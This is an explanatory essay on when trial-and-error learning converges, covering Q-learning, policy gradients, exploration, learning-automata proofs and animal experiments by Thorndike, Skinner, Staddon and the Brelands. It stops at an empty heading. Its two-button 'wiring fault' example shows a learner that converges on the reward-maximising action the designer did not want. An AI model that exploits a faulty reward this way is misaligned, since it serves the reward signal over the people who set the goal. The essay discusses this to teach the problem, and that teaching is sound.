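# How reward design and action ordering determine whether trial-and-error learning converges

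## What trial-and-error learning is and what it means for it to converge

Trial-and-error learning is learning from the consequences of one's own actions. A learner, which may be an animal or a computer program, tries an action, receives a reward or a penalty, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that were rewarded. Psychologists have studied this in animals since the late nineteenth century. Computer scientists study it as reinforcement learning, and engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, large language models.

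In trial-and-error learning, the learner is given a number, the reward, after it acts and has to find behaviour that makes this number high, without being shown the right action. The learning "converges", roughly, when the learner settles down. The word covers several different outcomes, and a learner can achieve one of them without achieving the one its designer cares about.

### A box with eight buttons

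Imagine a box with eight buttons and a food tray. In each attempt, the learner makes eight presses, and the box delivers food only if the presses hit all eight buttons in one particular order. The box then resets for another attempt.

An *action* here is a press of one button. The *state* is the situation in which the learner acts, which for this box is the list of presses made so far in the current attempt. A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing actions, and it gives each action a probability in each state. A beginner's policy might be to press each button with probability 1/8. The *reward* is the number that follows each action. It is 0 for each of the first seven presses, and for the eighth it is 1 if the order was right and 0 otherwise. A task like this is called a Markov decision process if the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

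The learner's aim is a high *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the food that arrives seven steps after a correct first press is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, at the time of that press. Discounting favours quick routes to a reward and keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

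Each of the eight presses can land on any of eight buttons, so there are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, and one of them pays. Random pressing needs about that many attempts on average. At one attempt per second that is 194 days. (A learner that started with the information that each button occurs exactly once would face only 40,320 orders, and other rules about order change the figure too.)

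### Two ways of learning from reward

The first method keeps a table of action values, written Q(s, a): the learner's current estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, set out the best-known rule for improving the table. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the learner makes this change:

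$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,]$$

The bracketed term is a new estimate of the return, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b available in the next state. The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one.

Suppose every entry for the eight-button box starts at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Until the first success, every update leaves the values at zero. When the right sequence occurs, the value of the eighth press rises to 0.5. The seventh press stays at zero because it was updated before the eighth had any value. The next time the learner gets the first seven presses right, the value of the seventh rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Then the sixth can rise, and so on back to the first. A learner that keeps pressing at random needs about 2.4 million further attempts, on average,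 before the correct first press has any value. After that, pressing the highest-valued button in each state opens the box every time.

The second method, the policy gradient, adjusts the policy directly. The learner has a set of adjustable numbers θ. In the simplest case these are one score for each button in each state, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by making each button's probability proportional to e raised to its score. After an attempt, the learner makes the following change for each action it took:

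$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The last factor is the direction to move θ to make the action just taken more probable. The factor (G − b) is the return minus a baseline b, which is often a running average of recent rewards. The update makes the action more likely if the return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

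Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this family of rules as REINFORCE and proved that the average update never points in a direction that decreases expected reward. If all parameters share the same step size, the average update points in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. REINFORCE is still in use. For example, *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a paper on auditing trained learners, used it to train small neural networks, with a learned estimate of each state's value as the baseline.

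The two methods respond very differently to a first success on the eight-button box. Under REINFORCE with α = 1, a baseline of zero and no discounting, one success raises the probability of each of the eight winning presses from 12.5% to about 28%. The chance of producing the whole sequence rises from 1 in 16.8 million to roughly 1 in 27,000. This works because REINFORCE spreads credit evenly over every step of an attempt, and every step was needed to open this box. In a task where half the actions were irrelevant, those actions would get the same boost. Williams reported that the version for multi-step tasks was especially slow in simulations, and attributed this to the even spreading of credit.

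Neither method can learn anything before its first success. The policy-gradient update, for example, is zero when the return and the baseline are both zero.

### Why the learner has to explore

Reward carries information only about actions that the learner has tried. A learner that always takes the action with the highest current estimate may never find out that another one is better, because the estimate for the untried action never gets a chance to change. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, point out that such a purely greedy learner does not, in general, reach the best behaviour. They also note that greedy learning produced some impressive systems anyway, among them the best backgammon program of its day. So exploration is what a guarantee needs, and some tasks are forgiving enough to do without one.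 (In backgammon the dice supply a good deal of variety by themselves.)

The simplest way to keep exploring is to choose a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise the action that currently looks best. Policy-gradient learners explore by sampling actions from the policy, which is random until training makes it nearly deterministic.

Exploration causes mistakes even when a learner has nothing left to learn. With perfect action values for the eight-button box and ε = 0.1, a learner makes each press correctly with probability 0.9125 and gets all eight right only 48% of the time. The usual solution is to reduce exploration over time, slowly enough that every action still gets tested. Singh and colleagues note that a learner that keeps exploring can adapt forever, but its actions never become optimal in the ordinary sense.

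Continued exploration can change which action is best. Singh and colleagues built a task with three states in which, if the learner never explores, moving right from the middle state is worth 75.8 and moving left 74.9. If half of its actions are exploratory, moving left is worth 58.8 and moving right 58.6, because a random action on the right-hand side can reduce the reward.

### Three meanings of "converge"

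Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, give the standard definition: a learner has converged when its behaviour or performance in each state of the environment stops changing. That is a reasonable technical definition, but it doesn't mention whether the behaviour is any good. It helps to separate three claims:

1. The learner's estimates stop changing.
2. Its policy becomes the best one for the reward it receives.
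3. Its behaviour matches the target, meaning what the designer wanted.

A box with two buttons shows how a learner can converge on an action its designer didn't want. Button A always gives a reward of 1, and button B always gives a reward of 2. The designer wants the learner to press A, and B gives more only because of a wiring fault.

Suppose a greedy learner starts with both estimates at zero and happens to press A. Its estimate for A rises above zero, so it keeps pressing A forever. The estimates settle at 1 for A and 0 for B. They have converged in the first sense, but the policy is not the best one for the reward, since B gives twice as much reward. If the learner explores, it finds B, its estimates settle at 1 for A and 2 for B, and it presses B every time once exploration fades. This learner has converged in the second sense, because its policy is the best one for the reward, but it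 still does the wrong thing.

The greedy learner failed to maximise its reward, but it is the one that does what the designer wanted. When the reward is faulty, a learner that is worse at finding reward can behave better, so the third claim does not depend on the second.

Policy-gradient learners can also settle too early, as Williams acknowledged. If the baseline is zero in the two-button box, every press makes that button more likely to be pressed again, because both buttons give a positive reward. An early run of As can therefore leave the learner pressing A permanently. Williams compares the process to a random walk between two traps, in which the walker drifts toward the better end but always has some chance of falling in at the worse one. A baseline of 1.5 removes the problem in this case. A's reward is below the baseline and B's is above it, so pressing A makes A less likely and pressing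 B makes B more likely. Every update then moves the learner toward B, which is the direction the designer doesn't want while the wiring fault is in place.

"Stops changing" needs a careful definition when the learner has a memory. Such a learner might alternate A, B, A, B forever, so that its action changes at every press even though it has, in an obvious sense, finished learning. Abel and colleagues propose looking at the learner's internal states instead. On one of their two definitions, behaviour has converged when the smallest number of internal states that could produce all the learner's future behaviour can no longer fall. The alternating learner will always need two states, so it counts as converged. This definition extends the first claim to learners with memory but does not address the third.

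The mathematical guarantees concern the first two claims. Watkins and Dayan proved that the action values in Q-learning converge to their correct values with probability 1 if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes meet certain conditions. Once the values are correct, taking the highest-valued action in each state is the best policy. But "correct" and "best" are relative to whatever reward the learner receives, so theorems of this type cannot be used to detect the faulty wire.

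### Convergence in the limit and convergence in time to be useful

A sequence of estimates converges to a number if, for any margin of error, there is some point after which the estimates stay within that margin of the number. The definition does not limit how late that point may come.

The eight-button box meets the requirements of Watkins and Dayan's theorem, so a learner that explores forever will master it. A box with twenty buttons and a twenty-press sequence also meets them, but it has 20²⁰ possible sequences, or about 10²⁶. A program making a million random attempts per second would need over three trillion years, on average, to receive its first reward.

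Researchers therefore also measure *sample complexity*, the amount of experience a learner needs to get within a stated error. For Q-learning, *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) defines it as the number of samples needed to bring even the worst entry in the table within a margin ε of its true value, either with high probability or on average. This measure shows how the number of samples needed grows with the size of the task. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the early proofs did not show this, because they let the number of samples go to infinity while holding the size of the task fixed, which gives little guidance when the task is enormous.

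How far apart can the two kinds of convergence be? Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, give an extreme answer. Earlier work had proved that the softmax policy gradient always reaches the best policy in the limit. Li and colleagues constructed tasks, with at most three actions per state, on which the method needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

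updates to come within an average of 0.07 of the best achievable return. Here |S| is the number of states, η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. The effective horizon sits in the exponent of an exponent.

The tasks are built around a chain of key states. The time to learn each one is at least roughly the time for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one state takes 1,000 updates, every second state after it takes at least about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. Learning is this slow because credit has to pass back along the chain. Bad luck and poor exploration are not the cause, since the proof gives the learner the exact gradient at every step and starts it from a uniform policy.

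This is a worst case on tasks designed to be hard, and ordinary tasks may not behave this way. It also applies only to the plain update rule. For a modified version, the natural policy gradient, other researchers had already proved an upper limit on the number of updates that does not depend on the number of states and grows only with the square of the effective horizon. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the practical success of related methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm.

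The theory of practical convergence is still incomplete. Chen and colleagues report that standard Q-learning uses more samples than necessary in some regimes, whereas methods that first estimate how the environment works and then plan with that estimate can reach the theoretical minimum. But those results are mostly for tasks small enough to write down as a table. They write that even in 2026, sharp and complete results exist only for relatively basic settings.

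## Animal experiments on earned and unearned rewards, 1898 to 1985

Psychologists ran real versions of the eight-button box long before anyone had a mathematical theory of it. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden crates about 20 inches long, put food outside where they could see it, and timed their escapes. The door opened when the cat did something simple, such as pulling a wire loop or pressing a lever.

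Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, which reprints his 1898 monograph, lists one cat's escape times over 24 trials in a box with a loop at the front. The first escape took 160 seconds, the next three took 30, 90 and 60, and from the sixteenth trial on, none took more than 10. The cat improved unevenly and mostly gradually, with no single trial at which it seemed to understand how the box worked. It clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until some movement happened to catch the loop, and over many trials the useless movements disappeared.

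That initial scramble is the cat's exploration, and it comes from instinct. Two of the twelve cats, one old and one sluggish, hardly struggled. A cat that does nothing never finds the loop, so Thorndike had to let these two out and feed them a few times before they would try.

Every cat Thorndike tried in the five easiest boxes learned to escape. Boxes that required two or three separate acts were hard. In one, the cat had to step on a platform, pull a string and push a bar aside, apparently in any order, and it got nothing for doing only some of these. One cat never perfected this despite a great many trials.

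### The law of effect

Thorndike generalised these results into the *law of effect*. If satisfaction accompanies or closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected to the situation and more likely to recur there. Discomfort has the opposite effect. Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to bring about, so an experimenter has to watch an animal to find out what satisfies it.

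The law holds "other things being equal", and one of those things is the delay before the reward. Thorndike expected that a cat would quickly learn to turn a button that opened the door after one second, and would almost certainly never learn if the door took 500 seconds to open. The discount factor γ in the mathematical version also reduces the influence of late rewards, but it does so by lowering their value, whereas Thorndike thought animals learned less from them.

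The law requires only that satisfaction follow the act, even if the act did not cause it. This makes little difference in a puzzle box, where the door stays shut until the cat does the right thing, but it matters a great deal when food arrives regardless of what the animal does.

### Shaping and chaining

Thorndike had to wait for his cats to hit on the whole act by accident. The influential behaviourist B. F. Skinner popularised *shaping*, in which the trainer avoids this wait by rewarding a rough approximation to the target behaviour and then requiring closer and closer ones. *The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson, 2001) traces Skinner's first attempt to do this by hand to 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill, where he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl by swiping a small wooden ball with its beak.

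To teach a dog to hold its head high, the trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall and gives food whenever the dog's head rises above it. The dog soon raises its head above the line more often, and the trainer then picks a slightly higher line. At every stage, some of the dog's ordinary movements already earn food, so the reward is never very rare. The trainer uses judgement to decide how fast to raise the line, and later researchers tried to compute this rate.

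To test Skinner's confidence in the method, *LOOK* magazine brought him a young Dalmatian named Agnes in 1952 and asked him to make her run up a wall. It took 20 minutes. Peterson thinks luck helped, because Dalmatians are known for jumping and other breeds might have taken longer.

Skinner used the photographer's flash as a reward. Before the session, he had followed each flash with a cube of beef until the flash itself worked as a reward. Psychologists call such a signal a *conditioned reinforcer*. It lets the trainer mark the right movement the instant it happens and give the meat a moment later.

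Conditioned reinforcers also explain *chaining*, in which a trainer builds a sequence one act at a time. Each act changes the animal's situation, and the new situation is the cue for the next act. Once the last act reliably produces food, its cue has become a signal for food, so reaching that cue rewards the act before it. Q-learning passes value back from the eighth press to the seventh in the same way.

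A trainer can teach a chain of actions starting with either the last action or the first. Keller Breland, one of the students at the flour mill, and Marian Breland started with the last action when they trained chickens to deliver toy capsules to customers. Each chicken first learned to peck a stationary capsule off the end of a slide for food, then learned to pull the loop that released a capsule onto the slide. The Brelands started with the first action when they trained a raccoon, giving it food for picking up a coin and later requiring it to drop the coin into a box as well.

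Suppose a trainer teaches the eight-button box backwards, making the first seven presses and leaving only the last to the learner. Random pressing finds the right button in eight tries on average. The trainer then makes only the first six presses, and continues removing one press at a time until the learner does all eight. If the learner remembers each press after one success, the whole sequence takes about 64 tries, compared with 16.8 million for a learner that has to find it all at once.

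### Food that comes regardless

In all these procedures the animal earns its reward. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) describes what happened when pigeons received food they had not earned. He kept the birds at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, and held it there for 5 seconds, regardless of what the pigeon did.

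Six of the eight birds developed a ritual clear enough for two observers to agree perfectly when counting it. One turned counter-clockwise about the cage, two or three times between feedings. Another thrust its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and one made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. Skinner saw none of these acts in noticeable strength before regular feeding began.

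He explained the behavior as the law of effect acting on coincidences. The bird tends to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the hopper appeared. The more often it repeats the act, the more likely the next feeding is to coincide with it, which strengthens the act further. The two-button learner with a baseline of zero has the same weakness. A simple mathematical model can describe how the bird's habit forms.

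Skinner argued that habits should form most readily when the feedings are close together. Shortly after eating, a pigeon is usually near the hopper doing one of a few things, so the next feeding is likely to come while it is repeating the same action. A longer gap gives it time to do other things and allows more unrewarded repetitions, which weaken the habit. He found 15 seconds very effective and one minute much less so, although a ritual could survive longer gaps once it had formed.

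One bird got free food once a minute, and its sharp head movement gradually became a hop from the right foot to the left. After Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it made few or no hops in a 10- or 15-minute stretch. The hopping returned when the food resumed. Skinner then extinguished the hopping a second time and restarted the food, but the bird began walking around the cage instead and never hopped again. He compared the bird's behavior to rituals for changing one's luck at cards.

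The paper is a few pages long and quite informal. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, notes that it omits the number of sessions and how close in time each ritual was to feeding. The second omission is serious because the paper explains the rituals entirely by that closeness.

### What pigeons do between feedings

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) supplied the missing measurements in *The "Superstition" Experiment*. An observer pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of behaviour, which let Staddon and Simmelhag plot what each bird did in each second after food. Four pigeons got free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, for 72 to 137 daily sessions each. For comparison, two of these birds and two new ones got food only by pecking a lit key at least 12 seconds after the last feeding.

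The behaviour settled into two kinds. Just after food, the birds performed what Staddon and Simmelhag called *interim activities*, such as turning, flapping or walking along the wall, which varied from bird to bird. About halfway through the 12-second interval, a *terminal response* replaced these and usually lasted until the food arrived. In all four birds on free food, the terminal response eventually became pecking at the wall around the hopper.

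Interim activities are a problem for Skinner's account because they rarely occurred close to food, so accidental reward can hardly have sustained them. The development of the terminal response is a worse problem. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening. They were also most often doing this when food came, so on Skinner's account the behavior should have grown stronger. Instead, it disappeared abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird made the change between its seventh and eighth sessions. It had never pecked the wall before, so accidental reward cannot have strengthened its pecking before the change.

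When food depended on pecking, the birds still went through much the same sequence, and Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the requirement mainly determined where the birds pecked. They also cited a 1969 experiment by D. R. Williams and H. Williams in which a key lit up before each feeding. Pigeons pecked the lit key even though each peck turned off the light and cancelled that feeding, whereas a learner that only repeated rewarded actions would have stopped.

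Staddon and Simmelhag proposed instead that the passage of time had become a signal for food, and that pigeons peck in response to such a signal much as they do to food itself. Psychologists call this *stimulus substitution*. In Staddon and Simmelhag's view, inherited tendencies supply the candidate behaviours and reward then eliminates some of them. They did not think substitution explained every case. One of their birds kept its head in the hopper as its terminal response until they changed the feeding schedule, and other laboratories had seen rituals other than pecking last for a long time.

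That caution was justified. *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) reported nine experiments, mostly with food every 15 seconds in a large chamber, and found very little pecking. Within the first two sessions, nearly all the pigeons showed the same pattern. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper, then came back and moved along the hopper wall, stepping from side to side, bumping it with the breast, swinging the neck and bobbing the head.

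Several of the experiments tested accidental reward directly:

- Timberlake and Lucas trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then made the food free. If coincidence were enough, the trained act had a large head start. It declined rapidly in all four birds, and the usual wall pattern replaced it.
- They stopped the food for 12 sessions, until the birds stood motionless, and then restarted it. The birds went back to their old behaviour, whereas Skinner's bird had picked up a new ritual.
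- They rewarded birds for staying close to the hopper. This did not consistently increase the wall pattern, although real rewards should do at least as much as accidental ones.
- They cancelled the food whenever a bird was close to the hopper. All four birds developed the wall pattern anyway. One soon gave it up, two reduced it over several days, and one persisted.

Each experiment used only four to eight birds, but the similarity between birds is hard to explain by chance. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food triggers existing parts of the pigeon's food-seeking behaviour. When they moved the hopper to the middle of the floor, two of the four birds mainly circled it with their heads down, as pigeons do when searching the ground for seed. The wall pattern was harder to interpret. It somewhat resembled the begging of young pigeons, but Timberlake and Lucas drew no conclusion about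 its function.

### How much of Skinner's account survives

Skinner's strongest evidence was that the rituals varied between birds. As *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* explains, he took this to mean that the acts were arbitrary rather than typical of the species. Timberlake and Lucas saw pieces of most of his rituals in their own birds, as parts of one common pattern. They suspected that Skinner had watched his birds early in training, when behaviour may be more varied, and had counted any behaviour that increased, whether it came just before or just after food. This is plausible, but Skinner never reported his observations in detail, so it remains a guess.

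Skinner had conceded part of the point in 1948, when he wrote that a clock set to 15 seconds in effect rewards whatever pigeons commonly do 15 seconds after eating, so the acts were never entirely arbitrary. But he continued to defend the general idea of accidental learning. In a 1957 paper with W. H. Morse, which Peterson quotes, he argued that a stimulus that happens to be present when reward arrives can also gain control over behaviour.

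The best later evidence for Skinner's view comes from animals that first earned their food and then got it free. Timberlake and Lucas cite work by Morse and Skinner in 1958 and by Richard Herrnstein in 1966 in which animals kept responding as if their responses still mattered. For example, pigeons trained to peck a key went on pecking. Timberlake and Lucas replied that pecking a lit key is close to natural feeding, so frequent food can keep it going without accidental reinforcement. They did not test this with a lit key, and their own birds, which stopped pecking, had only about three days of training.

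Inherited feeding behaviour probably determines most of what a pigeon does, and when, if food arrives at short, regular intervals. Accidental reward may still modify the details. Timberlake and Lucas found that earlier training and real rewards changed the form of the behaviour somewhat, and they accepted that they could not rule out coincidence helping to maintain it. Skinner's account also more easily explains the different ritual his hopping bird adopted after extinction, though this evidence comes from a single bird.

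### Instinctive drift

The Brelands found that inherited behaviour mattered even when animals had to earn their food. The bowling pigeon had impressed Keller Breland so much that he left academic psychology to train animals commercially, as Skinner recalls in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (2022). By 1961 the couple had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. Much of this work went well, but *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) also described a series of failures that their training in behaviourism had not prepared them for.

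A raccoon readily learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go of it over a box. When it had to deposit two coins for each reward, it spent minutes rubbing them together, dipping them into the box and pulling them out again. The rubbing got worse over time, even though it never earned the raccoon any food.

Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. At first they did this quickly and neatly. Over weeks or months, one pig after another began dropping the coins on the way, rooting at them and tossing them in the air. One eventually took about 10 minutes to move four coins six feet and was not getting enough to eat. The Brelands suspected a lack of appetite, but the problem got worse when they made the pigs hungrier.

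Among the chickens trained to deliver capsules, at least 20% began dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor.

The Brelands used the term *instinctive drift* for the way an animal's behaviour gradually shifts toward strong instincts that are close to the trained act. Raccoons rub and wash crayfish, pigs root for food, and chickens break open seed pods. Accidental reward is a poor explanation, because the new behaviour delayed or prevented the food. The pigs had already mastered the behaviour that brought the most reward, and they moved away from it while the reward stayed the same. A Q-learner that had correct action values and chose the highest one would have kept doing the trained behaviour.

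The paper's cases were chosen "more or less at random" from a commercial business, so they don't show how common drift is. Most of the capsule chickens learned their job. But the cases refute the assumption that an animal can learn any response about equally well to any stimulus. Thorndike had seen a hint of this in the 1890s, when he released cats from a box for licking or scratching themselves. They learned to do it, but the act shrank to something like a quick wave of the paw. If he then kept the door shut, the cat did not promptly repeat the act the way it would have pressed a lever again, and Thorndike wrote that he did not know why.

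Skinner had compared conditioning to a sculptor shaping a lump of clay, in *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 6*, as quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation. The comparison is flawed because animals, unlike clay, have habits of their own. Skinner did accept that evolution produces reflexes and that the capacity for conditioning has survival value. Even so, Marian Breland Bailey recalled in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms* that he at first saw the 1961 paper as a desertion of behaviour analysis, though they later made up.

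The Brelands went on using rewards, but paid more attention to what each species was inclined to do. They had once tried to teach chickens to stand still on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half of the birds started scratching vigorously at it. So the Brelands dropped that requirement, added a four-note tune, and exhibited the birds as dancing chickens.

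## Proofs that trial-and-error learning converges, 1950s to 2000

Thorndike's law of effect is stated in words and gives no way to calculate how much one reward strengthens an act, or how strong the act finally becomes. Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, replaced it with a mathematical model. Their learner chooses between two actions, each with some probability, and every event, such as a reward, changes those probabilities by a fixed linear formula. They applied the model to rats in a T-shaped maze, dogs in avoidance training, and people in verbal-learning and two-choice experiments. The formula allowed mathematicians to study how the probabilities behave in the long run, and Karlin (1953) published an early analysis in *Some Random Walks Arising in Learning Models I*.

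Engineers later borrowed these models for control problems and called the learners *learning automata*. Narendra and Thathachar (1974), in *Learning Automata A Survey*, compare such a learner to a student answering a multiple-choice question for a teacher who sometimes rejects the right answer or accepts a wrong one. The student has to find the answer that the teacher rejects least often.

### Two update rules for two buttons

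A learner faces a box with two buttons, and each press brings either a reward or a penalty. Button A brings a penalty 20% of the time and button B 60% of the time. The learner doesn't know these figures. It keeps a single number, p, its probability of pressing A.

After a reward, the learner moves p a fraction a of the way toward the button it just pressed. If a = 0.1 and p = 0.5, a rewarded press of A raises p to 0.55, and a rewarded press of B lowers it to 0.45. The two classic rules differ only in how they handle a penalty:

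- *Reward-penalty* treats a penalty for one button as if it were a reward for the other.
- *Reward-inaction* leaves p where it was.

*Extended Distributed Learning Automata* (2013) writes reward-penalty and reward-inaction as one formula with separate step sizes for rewards and penalties. Setting the step sizes equal gives reward-penalty, and setting the penalty step to zero gives reward-inaction. The two learners behave quite differently in the long run.

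Under reward-penalty, p moves toward 1 after a rewarded press of A or a penalised press of B. The chance of one or the other is 0.8p + 0.6(1 − p). In all other cases p moves toward 0. The average change per press is therefore

$$E[\Delta p] = a\,[\,0.8p + 0.6(1-p) - p\,] = a\,(0.6 - 0.8p)$$

This expression is positive when p is below 0.75 and negative when p is above it, so the learner's probability of pressing A hovers around 75%. In general, the balance point is B's penalty probability divided by the sum of the two penalty probabilities. The average of p over many runs follows the same equation exactly, because the expression is linear in p. *Learning Automata Possessing Ergodicity of the Mean* (Thathachar and Oommen, 1983) describes reward-penalty as the only rule then known to have a closely related property.

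The learner never settles at the balance point of 75%. With a step size of a = 0.1, p typically strays about 11 percentage points from it, and with a = 0.01 about 3. A smaller step reduces these fluctuations, but they stay centred on 75%. Even if p reached 1, it would not stay there, because one press of A in five brings a penalty that lowers p.

At the balance point, 30% of presses bring a penalty, compared with 40% for random pressing and 20% for always pressing A. Narendra and Thathachar call a learner *expedient* if it does better than chance in the long run, and reward-penalty achieves only that.

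Under reward-inaction, only rewards matter, and the average change is

$$E[\Delta p] = a\,[\,0.8\,p(1-p) - 0.4\,(1-p)\,p\,] = 0.4\,a\,p(1-p)$$

This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so there is no balance point in that range. At p = 1 the learner presses only A and p stops changing, and the same is true of B at p = 0. The psychologist M. Frank Norman proved in *On the Linear Model with Two Absorbing Barriers* (1968) that p always approaches one of these two ends and that the learner switches buttons only finitely many times.

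As with REINFORCE, a lucky early run can leave the learner at the wrong end. Norman also proved upper and lower bounds on the probability of this. For a learner that starts at p = 0.5 in this box, the probability is between 17% and 22% if a = 0.5, and between about 1 in 2,900 and 1 in 540 if a = 0.1. The risk falls exponentially as the step shrinks but never reaches zero. Narendra and Thathachar call a rule like this *ε-optimal*, meaning that a suitable step size can bring its average performance arbitrarily close to the best.

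Researchers at first believed, wrongly, that reward-inaction was fully optimal. They argued that the average of p must rise to 1 because it rises with every press and cannot exceed 1. Narendra and Thathachar point out that a quantity can keep rising forever and still level off below its upper bound. With a = 0.5, the average of p levels off at around 0.8, because about a fifth of the runs end at B.

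Smaller steps make learning slower. Ignoring chance variation, a reward-inaction learner takes about 115 presses to get from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99 with a = 0.1, and about 1,150 with a = 0.01. Settling permanently on one action is also a drawback if the box changes. Narendra and Thathachar note that when the penalty probabilities drift slowly, an ε-optimal learner tends to lock on to one action and lose the ability to switch. They consider it unclear which of the two kinds of rule to choose in such cases.

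Animal learning seems closer to reward-inaction, at least in some experiments. Norman cites seven studies in which subjects who could not correct a wrong choice eventually chose the better-rewarded option in a very high proportion of trials. When experimenters allowed corrections, the results varied with species and task.

### Why unearned reward still produces a habit

Now suppose the box pays on half of all presses, whichever button the learner chooses. Under reward-inaction the average change in p is

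$$E[\Delta p] = 0.5\,a\,[\,p(1-p) - (1-p)\,p\,] = 0$$

The button that the learner favours gets more rewards, but each reward moves p a shorter distance because p has less room left to rise, and these two effects cancel exactly.

Although the average change in p is zero, each reward still moves p up or down. The average squared step is 0.5a²p(1 − p), which is positive except when p is 0 or 1. So p wanders until it gets stuck near 0 or 1, and the learner then almost always chooses the same action, even though the rewards did not depend on its choices.

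The probability of each habit follows from the same calculation. Suppose p starts at 0.7. Since the average change is always zero, the average of p over many runs stays at 0.7. Every run eventually ends at 0 or 1, so 70% of them must end at 1 to keep that average. The probability of ending on an action therefore equals the probability that the learner chose it at the start. Norman proved this and showed that it holds however often the box gives a reward. This gives Skinner's account of pigeon rituals a precise form, and the same reasoning is useful for language models trained on random rewards.

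A smaller step doesn't help here, because it delays the habit without changing which habit is likely. Norman's formulas measure this delay as the average number of switches between buttons. When both buttons pay half the time, a learner starting at p = 0.5 switches about 95 times with a = 0.1 and about 9,950 times with a = 0.01. When A pays 80% of the time and B 40%, the corresponding figures are about 23 and 250. Making the step ten times smaller therefore multiplies the switches by roughly a hundred when the buttons pay equally and by roughly ten when one pays more often.

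*Slow Learning with Small Drift in Two-Absorbing-Barrier Models* (Norman, 1971) analyzes the case where one button is only slightly better, using a continuous approximation like those in population genetics. The result depends on the difference between the reward probabilities, divided by the step size a. If A is rewarded 51% of the time and B 50%, a learner starting at p = 0.5 ends on A in about 55% of runs with a = 0.1 and about 88% with a = 0.01. When the advantage is this small, a learner that takes large steps settles on a button almost as arbitrarily as if the reward did not depend on its choice.

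### The Q-learning theorem

The learning automata described so far face the same choice on every trial. They have no states, so they cannot learn that the right button depends on what they pressed before. Q-learning handles tasks with this kind of dependence, and its convergence theorem is the best-known guarantee in the field. According to *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021), Christopher Watkins outlined the first proof in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan gave the full proof in 1992.

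The theorem states that every entry Q(s, a) in the learner's table converges, with probability 1, to its correct value. "With probability 1" means that exceptions are conceivable, such as a fair coin that lands heads forever, but have a total probability of zero. The conditions are these:

1. There are finitely many states and actions, and the learner keeps a separate table entry for each pair. The probabilities of the next state and the average reward depend only on the current state and action, and they do not change over time.
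2. No reward is larger in size than some fixed number. Otherwise a single enormous reward could wreck the estimates at any time, however long the learner had been averaging.
3. The discount factor is below 1. Watkins and Dayan sketch an extension to undiscounted tasks that are certain to end eventually.
4. The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan admit that this is a strong requirement, but argue that where outcomes depend on chance, no method could guarantee finding the best policy with less.
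5. For each state and action, the step sizes α₁, α₂, α₃, … add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

The least intuitive condition is that the step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the learner can move any distance away from a bad initial guess. If the steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to only 1, and the initial guess keeps about 29% of the weight in the estimate no matter how much evidence comes in.

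The squares must have a finite sum so that random variation eventually dies out. Consider a learner that estimates the value of a coin toss paying 1 or 0, with a constant step of 0.1. Its estimate goes on fluctuating around 0.5 by about 0.11 in either direction, because each new toss always counts for a tenth of the estimate. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … satisfy both requirements, and for the coin they give the ordinary average of all tosses so far. Steps of 1/√t shrink too slowly, since their squares are 1/t and add up to infinity. (The eight-button box can do with a constant step of 0.5, because nothing in it is random.)

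### Why the values converge

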